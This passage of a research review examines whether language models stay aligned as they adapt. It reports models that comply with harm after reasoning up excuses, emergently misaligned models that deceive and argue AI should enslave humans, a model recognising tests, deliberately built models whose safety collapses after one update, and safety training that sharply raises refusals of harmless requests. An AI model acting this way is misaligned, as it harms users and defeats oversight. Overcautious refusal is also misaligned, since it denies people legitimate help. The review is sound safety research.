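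Collusion spread over the next rounds if two or four agents were enough for it to succeed. In one game, five of the eight agents trained by reinforcement learning colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. If success needed six or eight agents, early failures often reduced collusion almost to zero.

The name "collusion" makes the finding sound worse than it is. The agents' prompts never mentioned collusion and offered a choice between investing in a shared pool and keeping their money. A successful investment made everyone richer at nobody's expense. The experiment shows that a few results can override or strengthen a trained preference, but it is weak evidence that agents will abandon a rule that protects people.

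The results differed in a third game, in which eight agents bargained over a number, such as a city's limit on night-time noise. Some were told to push it up and others to push it down. Over six rounds, the original Qwen3 4B and GPT-4.1 mini increasingly proposed changes that went against their roles, while a version of Qwen3 4B with preference training kept to its role throughout. So training can keep its effect as agents gain experience, at least for a simple rule over a few rounds.

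### How the results fit the three views

The view that experience corrects skills but not values fits the runs on maths alone, in which accuracy rose and harmful compliance barely changed. It also fits the refund habit, because a high rating gave the agent no sign that the refund was unreasonable. But skills didn't always improve. Agents that worked on easy problems learned a method that failed on hard ones, and a medical agent that recommends deep breathing for a gunshot wound is failing in skill as well as in values. The view also doesn't explain why notes on ordinary coding would cut refusals so sharply.

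The view that alignment keeps pace with skill has less support. Pope expects the evidence behind a new skill to help people supervise it, and researchers did learn from the logs how the refund habit began. But they read the logs as part of an experiment, and a company would have to read them before the habit spread. Claude's results and the bargaining game show that good conduct can last as a system gains experience, but not that it improves as skill does.

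The view that adaptation has no built-in tendency to help or harm fits the most results. Compliance with harmful requests rose or fell depending on which requests the researchers mixed with the maths, agents became more or less willing to invest depending on their early results, and biased ratings made models less honest than normal ratings did. The results that fit this view least well are those in which harmless tasks weakened refusals. The view can accommodate them if agents learn to complete whatever they are given, but that explanation came after the results. Predicting which harmless tasks weaken refusals would be a stronger test.

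Feedback that records only successes could teach an agent to complete requests it should decline. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent receives 1,000 requests and should decline 20 of them. It declines 18 and completes the rest. A memory that keeps only completed tasks will hold 982 records, including the two mistakes but none of the correct refusals. More experience won't correct the imbalance, because the memory will leave out later refusals too. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* similarly argues that selection favours capability over safety whenever the score leaves safety out.

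Recording failures isn't enough if the ratings are wrong. The agents in the 40 handwritten cases saw as many failures as successes and still copied the bad actions. If success means a satisfied customer, the memory can record a correct refusal to give a refund as a failure.

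## Are values lost, or only the habit of refusing?

Most experiments on adaptation count refusals, and a fall in the count can have several causes. A model that used to decline requests for malware but now writes it may no longer recognise malware as harmful, or it may recognise the harm and write the code anyway. Its aims may also have changed, in which case it should behave differently even when nobody asks for anything harmful.

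Distinguishing lost values from a lost habit of refusing requires measuring three things: compliance, judgement and aims. Compliance is whether the model fulfils harmful requests. Judgement is whether it can still identify them as harmful, which researchers test by asking it or by examining its internal activity. Aims are harder to measure. Researchers usually ask open questions unrelated to the training, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and look for a common tendency in the answers.

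In an invented example, a model receives the same 1,000 harmful requests before and after adaptation. Its refusals fall from 95% to 60%, but both times it correctly labels 95% of the requests as harmful. After adaptation it fulfils 400 requests and mislabels only 50, so it fulfils at least 350 that it recognises as harmful. Lost knowledge of what is harmful therefore can't explain most of the fall in refusals.

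People who think experience corrects skills but not values would expect the model to still recognise harm, since that is a skill, but they would need another explanation for the lost refusals. Millidge's claim that judging extends further than doing would be half right, because the model could still judge harm but that judgement stopped controlling what it did. If adaptation has no direction of its own, the refusals were probably lost because the new data gave the model practice in answering and none in refusing. The figures can't show whether the model's aims changed, because every test was a request for something harmful.

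### Models that recognise harm and comply anyway

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found almost this pattern in models trained to reason step by step about maths, science or code. Before that training, the models fulfilled fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards they fulfilled 60% to 95%, yet they called 95% to 99% of the same requests unsafe when asked whether they were safe or unsafe. This test of judgement is lenient, because a model that called everything unsafe would get a perfect score.

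The models' written reasoning often contained an excuse. One model, asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, assumed that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences. Yong and Bach also tracked an internal signal of perceived harm in one of the models. The signal dropped after such an excuse, but hardly changed when they had the model rewrite the sentence without the excuse. So a model can begin with a correct judgement and weaken it as it reasons.

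Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, looked for the judgement inside models that answer without such reasoning. They used a probe, a simple formula that sorts a model's internal activity into two classes. They fitted probes to eight original models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the same probes, unchanged, to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data. The separation between the classes is

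d′ = (average score on harmful requests − average score on harmless requests) / spread of the scores

Harmful compliance rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. At the last token of the user's request, every version kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation, including one that fulfilled 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, however, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38%, and the others kept 87%. Less separation remained there in versions whose harmful compliance had risen more (a rank correlation of −0.87).

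The signal of harm is therefore present when the model has read the request, but much of it is gone when the model starts to answer. This fits the idea that safety training mainly affects the first words of a reply. The separation was easy partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other sources, the versions with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer.

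Some evidence suggests that the harm and refusal signals have different functions. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Pushing a model's activity in the direction associated with harm changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", so that direction doesn't just represent refusal. Pushing it in the direction associated with refusal generally left the answer at "No". This second result is less informative because a model could also answer "No" as a way of refusing.

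However, a surviving signal of harm does not show that the model's values survived, because a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Cao and colleagues also note that other researchers have found the same information in models with no safety training.

### Greater helpfulness as a rival explanation

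A model might fulfil more harmful requests because it has become keener to help, while giving harm as much weight as before. As a simplification, suppose a model complies when

a > w·p

where a is its tendency to help, p is its estimate of the harm, and w is the weight it gives to harm. Compliance rises if p falls, if w falls or if a rises. The experiments on judgement suggest that p mostly holds up, at least until the model starts to reason or answer. But the condition is the same as a/w > p, so only the ratio of a to w matters. Counting fulfilled requests can't show which of the two has changed.

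Some evidence suggests that models refuse less because they have learned to be more helpful. In Cao and colleagues' main experiment, training on the general instructions in Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 models, and training on Dolly did so in 18 of 21. School maths and medical exam questions rarely had this effect. Unlike the exam questions, Alpaca and Dolly show an assistant doing whatever it is asked. But Yong and Bach found that models had a stronger internal tendency to comply after training on science and maths problems, so general instructions aren't the only cause.

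Even if greater helpfulness fully explains why the model refuses less, the model is less well aligned, because its developers meant it to refuse, but it has not acquired a new and worse aim. The two explanations predict different behavior when a harmful answer would not help the user. For example, excessive helpfulness would not explain why a model gives a patient dangerous advice.

### Harm that nobody asked for

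In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code and not mention the flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then acted deceptively, gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans. This was the original case of emergent misalignment. Bad examples in a prompt can also produce it.

The most informative control kept the insecure code but gave a good reason for it, such as a lesson on computer security. The broad misconduct did not appear, so learning to write insecure code wasn't enough to cause it. The misconduct apparently arose because the original examples showed an assistant harming an unsuspecting user.

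Later studies found the effect with flawed advice on other subjects, at very different rates. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts on other subjects, respectively. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found rates of 6% to 12.6% in three models that had scored zero before training. Part of the variation comes from the scoring. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) rescored one set of answers with different judge models and cut-offs, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

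A model can also keep refusing harmful requests while its other behavior gets worse. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), an emergently misaligned model may still refuse direct requests for harm. A company that tested only whether a model refuses such requests could approve a misaligned one.

The spread of misconduct is surprising, since a model could learn to give bad advice about medicine and behave well elsewhere. Experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict it. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn the narrow behaviour, but only with an additional training penalty based on how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Without the penalty, training led to general misalignment, which fitted the data better, withstood disturbance better and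 had more influence on how the model predicted ordinary pretraining text. Put loosely, "give harmful answers" is a simpler rule than "give harmful answers, but only about medicine".

All this training data was flawed, so these results don't show that harmless adaptation changes a model's aims. They do matter for deployers whose data contain mistakes, such as a software company with years of insecure code in its archive. However, Gupta and colleagues also found some misalignment after training Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless but odd datasets. Of the model's coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic tastes and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. Rates this low depend heavily on the judge, so they are better evidence that the effect can occur than of its size.

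### An evil character, or ordinary generalisation?

A popular explanation is that flawed data teach a model to play a malicious character, who then behaves badly everywhere. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a more ordinary one, in which the model applies what it learned to whatever resembles the training data. They measured the resemblance before any flawed training took place:

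distance = 1 − cos(x, μ)

Here x is the original model's internal activity on a test prompt, μ is its average activity on the training prompts, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models behaved worse on prompts closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The researchers averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported results for the network layer where the relationship was strongest, so behavior on a single prompt is probably harder to predict. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that a model's activity before the flawed training partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly.

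The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. In models that they only prompted to be evil, they found no consistent relationship between distance and misconduct. This is evidence against the idea that training gives a model the same sort of character as a prompt does.

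Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found another regularity. If p₁ is the share of unsafe answers on the trained subject and p₂ the share on another subject, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(p₂) = α + β·Φ⁻¹(p₁)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, and α and β depend on the two subjects. With invented values of α = −1 and β = 0.5, unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would imply 16% on home repairs, and 98% would imply 51%. Roughly the same line fitted five models from different families, although predictions for a model left out of the calculation were less accurate. Excessive flattery spread more easily than unsafe advice, reaching other subjects at about the same rate as the trained one. That is a concern for systems that learn from user ratings, because a habit of flattering people who ask about contracts would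 probably extend to people who ask about their health.

The misaligned models also describe themselves inconsistently. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six flawed datasets. They counted how often the worst of ten answers was harmful, then asked each model whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one.

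| Flawed training data | Harmful answers (worst of ten) | Chose the misaligned AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial, sports and medical advice | 87% to 93% | 96% to 100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

A developer who relied on a questionnaire would have missed half of these models.

The ordinary explanation makes emergent misalignment less mysterious, but the model's behavior still changes well beyond refusals. A model that gives bad advice on medicine and everything similar has a broad fault, even if the fault weakens as topics become less like medicine and doesn't amount to a single evil character.

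### New characters from harmless facts

Harmless material can change a model's character when it identifies a particular person. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalization*, 2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B questions answered in the first person with facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border. None of the facts was harmful in itself. After about six, the model identified itself as Hitler half of the time. After about ten, it nearly always did, and its average alignment score on five unrelated questions had fallen from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a wider set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74.

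Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no such change, even with as many as 90 entries. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the change occurs only when the facts fit a character the model learned well in pretraining. A user's recipes and travel plans don't fit a mass murderer, so these experiments aren't evidence that ordinary use has the same effect.

It is harder to tell whether the model now has Hitler's values or is only acting a part. Sturgeon and colleagues tested factual beliefs, which are easier to check than aims. They had models take on 15 historical characters through instructions, biographical facts in the prompt, and fine-tuning, then used a probe to test whether the models internally represented the characters' mistaken beliefs as true. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones, fine-tuning Llama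 3.3 70B on a character moved the score for those beliefs by only 0.05. In an emergently misaligned version of the same model, the score for false claims about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, moved by 0.28.

The models' behaviour differed in the same way. When a user said that many experts disagreed, the models with historical characters stood by their characters' false beliefs 14% of the time, while the emergently misaligned model stood by its false claims 56% of the time. A more intensive kind of character training raised the rate for historical characters to 62% with a smaller internal change (0.12), so the boundary between acting and believing isn't sharp.

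These tests suggest that a briefly adopted character is mostly an act, at least where facts are concerned. They provide less evidence about values. If a system's values are whatever guides most of its choices, a character that changes its answers on many subjects also changes its values while it lasts. Harmful advice is equally dangerous whether or not the model is acting, but the distinction may affect how easily the change can be undone.

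### Changes that end and changes that last

A character trained into a model's weights returns in every new conversation, unlike one that comes from the prompt. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the Hitler facts, then tried to restore its usual character with examples in which it answered as an ordinary AI. The examples recovered about 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but about 14% after five.

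They explain this by adding up the evidence for a character:

log-odds of the character = starting level + change from fine-tuning + change from the prompt

Suppose, with invented figures, that the level starts at −6 and each contrary example in the prompt lowers it by 1. If light fine-tuning adds 8, the level rises to 2, a probability of 88%, and four contrary examples reduce that to 12%. If heavier fine-tuning adds 14, the probability is still 98% after the same four examples. The model may look much the same after either amount of training, because the character is dominant in both cases, but a correction in the prompt works only after the lighter training.

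Further training can reverse more, though not always completely. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions and then on the correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after training on the false answers, then fell to 0.43 after training on the correct ones. The largest model recovered best, from 0.80 to 0.18. The researchers also asked the models what they would prefer to do in various situations, and the score for harmful intentions fell from 0.92 to 0.09 after the second round of training. The models' stated aims had almost recovered but their conduct had not, although the harmfulness score counted only the worst of ten answers.

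A lasting change can be shallow. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals in every later conversation while leaving the model's ability to recognize harm intact. By contrast, ten facts in a prompt can change its answers on many subjects, but only until the conversation ends.

Stored memory combines features of both, since its effect persists across conversations but should end once someone deletes the right entries. Berczi and colleagues did not test memory. If their results apply to it, the hard part would be finding those entries, because each of the Hitler facts looked harmless by itself.

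## Can alignment be made to survive adaptation?

If ordinary precautions can keep a model aligned while its skills improve, the losses described so far come from current training methods rather than from adaptation itself. Researchers have tested several such precautions, mostly on open models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

### Removing the part of an update that conflicts with safety

A training step that improves a task may also weaken refusals. Gradient projection removes the part of the step that does so. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a basic version:

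1. Compute g_task, the gradient of the model's error on the task, and g_safe, the gradient of its error on a set of safety examples.
2. Take their inner product, ⟨g_task, g_safe⟩. If it is negative, a small step that reduces only the task error will increase the safety error.
3. In that case, replace the task gradient with g_task − (⟨g_task, g_safe⟩ / ‖g_safe‖²) · g_safe.
4. Update the weights with the result.

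Suppose the task gradient is (3, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 1). Their inner product is −1, and the corrected task gradient is (3, 0). The model still moves as far in the first direction but no longer moves in the second, which is the one that affects safety. The correction is only approximate, because the gradients change as the weights move.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tried this projection method in *SafeAnchor* while fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on medicine, law and code in turn. Their safety score, which combines refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias, fell from 91.4 to 67.4 with projection and to 43.6 with ordinary fine-tuning. The average task score rose from 38.2 to 59.2 with projection and to 62.7 with ordinary fine-tuning. Projection therefore halved the loss of safety and reduced the gain in skill by about a seventh.

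In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use orthogonal gradient projection for the reverse purpose, to protect skills from safety training. They compute gradients on a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers, remove those gradients' directions from each safety update, and recompute the gradients every few steps. The table shows the results of two successive stages of safety training, and higher scores are better.

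| Model and training | Safety on harmful requests | Following instructions | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| With projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary safety training | 99.9 | 43.3 | 69.0 |
| With projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 70.0 |

Projection saved nearly all of Qwen's ability to follow instructions and much of Llama's, though Llama lost some safety. Sun and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights but used at most two stages of training, so the results provide little evidence about long sequences of updates.

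Safety training can also damage skills. Without projection, it lowered Llama's instruction-following score by 24 points, much as harmless fine-tuning can make a model lose its refusals. This fits the idea that training harms whatever its data leave out. When the task and safety gradients conflict, *NeuronGuard* (2026) corrects one of them at random, so neither takes priority.

### Choosing examples by their gradients

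Another approach leaves the updates alone and changes the data. The method in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* works on one batch of training examples at a time:

1. Compute the model's error on each example, and drop those more than one standard deviation from the average.
2. Compute the size of the gradient for each remaining example, which shows how strongly it would change the model.
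3. Train on the examples closest to the median size, keeping a fifth of the batch.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on four tasks in sequence: general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives percentages averaged over the stages of training. The random method also trained on a subset of the data, so its results show how much of the benefit comes simply from training on less data.

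| Model | Harmful compliance: all data / random / selected | Task score: all data / random / selected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7 / 31.1 / 10.2 | 59.1 / 58.9 / 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2 / 31.9 / 18.3 | 46.5 / 46.8 / 46.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6 / 11.8 / 6.0 | 54.2 / 55.0 / 58.1 |

Harmful compliance fell by more than half in every model, with almost no loss of skill. Selection also protected earlier skills. Training on medical questions normally cut Qwen3's maths accuracy by 32.5 percentage points, but by only 2.5 with selection. Selection uses no information about safety, yet it preserved both refusals and maths, which suggests that much of the damage is ordinary forgetting.

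The examples with large gradients often had very short answers, as in classification tasks, which clash with a chatbot's wordy style. Capping every gradient's size hardly helped, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than the size of the steps. But choosing examples isn't always enough, because refusals can also collapse after training on examples that hardly conflict with safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that LoRA protected models well on small datasets but less well on large ones.

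### Protecting safety across successive domains

SafeAnchor combines projection with monitoring and repair. For each new domain, it goes through five steps:

1. Using 500 examples of refusals and helpful answers, find the directions in weight space that most affect safety. About eight per layer account for 90% of the sensitivity.
2. Remove those directions from each task update, strictly in the layers that matter most for safety and more loosely elsewhere.
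3. Penalise changes in the model's answers to the safety examples.
4. After training, test the model on 200 harmful requests. If its refusal rate is more than 5% below the original rate, train it briefly on the safety examples again.
5. Recompute the sensitive directions, because training may have moved them.

Guo and colleagues tested the whole method on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B over three domains, then added finance and science for Llama.

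| Method, on Llama 2 7B | Safety after three domains | Safety after five | Task score after three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.6 | 24.9 | 62.7 |
| Mixing in 10% safety data | 64.8 | 50.9 | 60.9 |
| Basic gradient projection | 67.4 | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 81.6 | 61.4 |

SafeAnchor kept most of the original safety score of 91.4 and gave up little skill. Results for Mistral were similar. Safety still fell by about two points per domain, with no sign of leveling off. Five domains is a short sequence for a deployed system, since Cursor's retraining cycle would produce five updates in about a day. Each of those updates is probably much smaller than training on a new domain, which took three passes through 5,000 examples, so these figures do not give the loss per live update.

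The safety score also doesn't count refusals of harmless requests, which can rise as harmful compliance falls. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on code, German summaries and science questions, mixing 500 safety examples into each set of 5,000 task examples. When Mistral was trained to imitate the written safe answers, it ended up complying with harmful requests 51.1 percentage points less often than the original model, but refusing harmless requests that merely sounded suspicious 53.4 points more often.

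When Mistral instead learned to match the original model's output probabilities on the same examples, harmful compliance fell by 5.4 points but unnecessary refusals rose by 5.1. Task scores stayed similar, so a company that checked only task scores and harmful compliance would have chosen the version that refused more legitimate requests.

All these methods act on weights. Adaptation through prompts and stored memories needs other safeguards, such as activation capping during a conversation or an instruction to treat old notes only as reference material.

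### Does better initial training last?

A developer could also try to align a model in a way that later training won't easily weaken. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compared ways of teaching models to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned the models on 10,000 harmless instructions. Models that had learned a fixed refusal quickly lost it, while those that had learned to explain why a request was harmful started safer and stayed safer.

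OpenAI tried two broader kinds of training in 2026. In alignment midtraining, which happens between pretraining and the later reasoning training, a model learns to predict fictional documents about AI systems that behave well, without being rewarded for its own conduct. In the other study, the model wrote its own replies and earned rewards for good conduct, mixed in with its other rewards until training ended. The midtraining study therefore tests whether an early influence survives a great deal of later training. The main results of the reward study don't test that, because no later training followed.

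OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and the third on neither. All three were then trained on reasoning in maths, code and similar subjects, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were small. On more realistic chat tests, the copy trained on documents about good AI systems and the copy trained on documents about bad ones mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the third. On tests of agents, the average differences were not significant. Overall, little useful effect of the early training remained. OpenAI suggests that other kinds of documents, or more of them, might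 work better.

Another result from the same experiment seems to count against the view that experience corrects only skills. Although none of the reasoning training rewarded alignment, scores improved during it on every chat test except one, which tested whether the model would resort to blackmail. Better reasoning may help a model work out what its developers want, as the view that alignment keeps pace implies, but it may also help a model recognise when it is being tested.

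Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues had more success with rewards in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote conversations that called for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields including health and law. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. They also trained a comparison model on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computing.

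The model with the new rewards did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit, by an average of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. It got significantly worse on three. Its skills held up or improved:

| Test | Comparison model | With rewards for good conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| Competition maths | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| Software engineering | 23.4% | 30.5% |
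| Following instructions | 16.4% | 17.6% |

Only the gains in science and software were statistically significant. Rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations produced no significant improvement on ten representative tests, so the rewards mattered more than the conversations. Good conduct also carried over between subjects. When the new conversations covered only health, the model avoided cheating on impossible coding tasks 40.0% of the time, up from 13.6%. A small drawback was that refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

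To test persistence, Jagadeesh and colleagues told the models to act as a bad medical adviser. The comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the other model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models followed a request to act as a good adviser about equally well, so the training had not simply made the model harder to steer.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The model trained with rewards for good conduct lost 0.31 on a health test, only slightly less than the 0.35 lost by an earlier model. On general questions about alignment, it lost only 0.07, while the earlier model lost 0.46. But the earlier model had not been through any reinforcement learning, including the ordinary kind, so we can't tell whether the rewards for good conduct made the difference. The researchers also tested only harmful instructions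 and harmful data, so we don't know how the model would fare after a long series of harmless updates.

### What testing before release cannot show

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a developer who sees only a model's answers can't certify before release that it will stay aligned after an update, even with unlimited questions. In the proof, a model is aligned if it never gives an answer from a list of forbidden ones, and it stays aligned if this remains true after one gradient update on a given dataset, whatever the size of the step.

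The reason is that different weights can give identical answers and still respond differently to training. Take a toy network with two weights, f(x) = w₂·w₁·x, and train it on a single example in which the input is 1 and the right answer is 2. With a squared error of ½(f − 2)² and a step size of 0.1, one update gives:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights w₁ and w₂ before | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
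| Answer to an input of 1, before | 1 | 1 |
| Weights w₁ and w₂ after | 1.1 and 1.1 | 10.01 and 1.1 |
| Answer to an input of 1, after | 1.21 | 11.01 |

Before the update, the models agree on every possible input. But each weight moves in proportion to the other one, so B's small second weight jumps and its answer shoots past the target. The proof uses the same idea with matrices, since

W₂W₁x = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x

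for any invertible matrix A. Changing A leaves every answer as it was but changes the effect of training. With enough spare units in the network, someone who knows the update can choose A so that the update produces particular forbidden answers. The number of answers they can hide grows in proportion to the number of units.

The proof covers a simplified network in which only the last part changes. It assumes that the model makes some error on the update data and that the network represents those data and the forbidden question in overlapping ways. The choice of A also depends on the exact data and step size. So the theorem shows that fragile models can exist but leaves open whether ordinary training creates them.

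Bakman and colleagues then built such models on purpose from Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. The fragile Llama answered 95.4% of one set of harmful requests safely before a single update on 32 everyday instructions, and 8.5% afterwards. The ordinary Llama barely changed, from 97.5% to 97.3%. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether anything this extreme arises by accident. They also point out that the fragile models did not behave exactly like the ordinary ones, so a thorough enough test might have caught them.

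Retesting after each update avoids part of the problem because it measures the model people will use. But a good result doesn't guarantee that the next version will be safe, and retesting can miss small losses unless the developer compares each version with the original, as SafeAnchor does. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that safety after a sequence of tasks depended heavily on which task came last, so a single test partway through could also be misleading.

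A developer could test likely updates on a copy of the model before release. This would reveal some fragile models, but only for updates like the ones tested. After an update on school maths, the fragile Llama still answered 92.3% of the harmful requests safely, so a test with maths alone would have missed its fragility. Systems that update on every request leave no time for a full test between updates, so it is safer for them to discard each change after use.

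### Who supplies the signal about values

These precautions take extra computing. Gradient-based selection adds 51% to the computing needed for training, and SafeAnchor's projection makes each training step about 18% slower. In one of Sun and colleagues' runs, projection lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

The more important requirement is human judgement. Somebody has to write the refusals, choose the harmful requests for the tests or decide what counts as a fair answer. Gradient-based selection needs no new safety examples, but it only preserves the effects of earlier safety training, and somebody still has to check that it worked. A compiler can reject bad code without such help, so this reliance on human judgement supports the view that experience corrects skills but not values.

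But developers have to design feedback for useful skills too. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 training examples for each domain and only 500 to protect safety. Sun and colleagues had to supply examples of helpful and truthful answers to keep safety training from eroding those qualities. In law or pension advice, where results come late or are hard to judge, a company that wants a better model has to pay experts to judge its answers. Even Cursor, which had automatic tests and live users, had to correct Composer's reward. These experiments added little feedback about values compared with what developers already put into teaching skills.

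Skills and values still differ when the signal is wrong or missing, because a flaw in a model's values is less likely than a flaw in its skills to show up as failed tasks. Methods that preserve alignment will also preserve the flaw. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's study, the original Mistral fulfilled more than half of the harmful requests, and training it to match its old outputs kept most of that behaviour. To remove such a flaw, someone has to notice it and then train the model on new examples or rewards.
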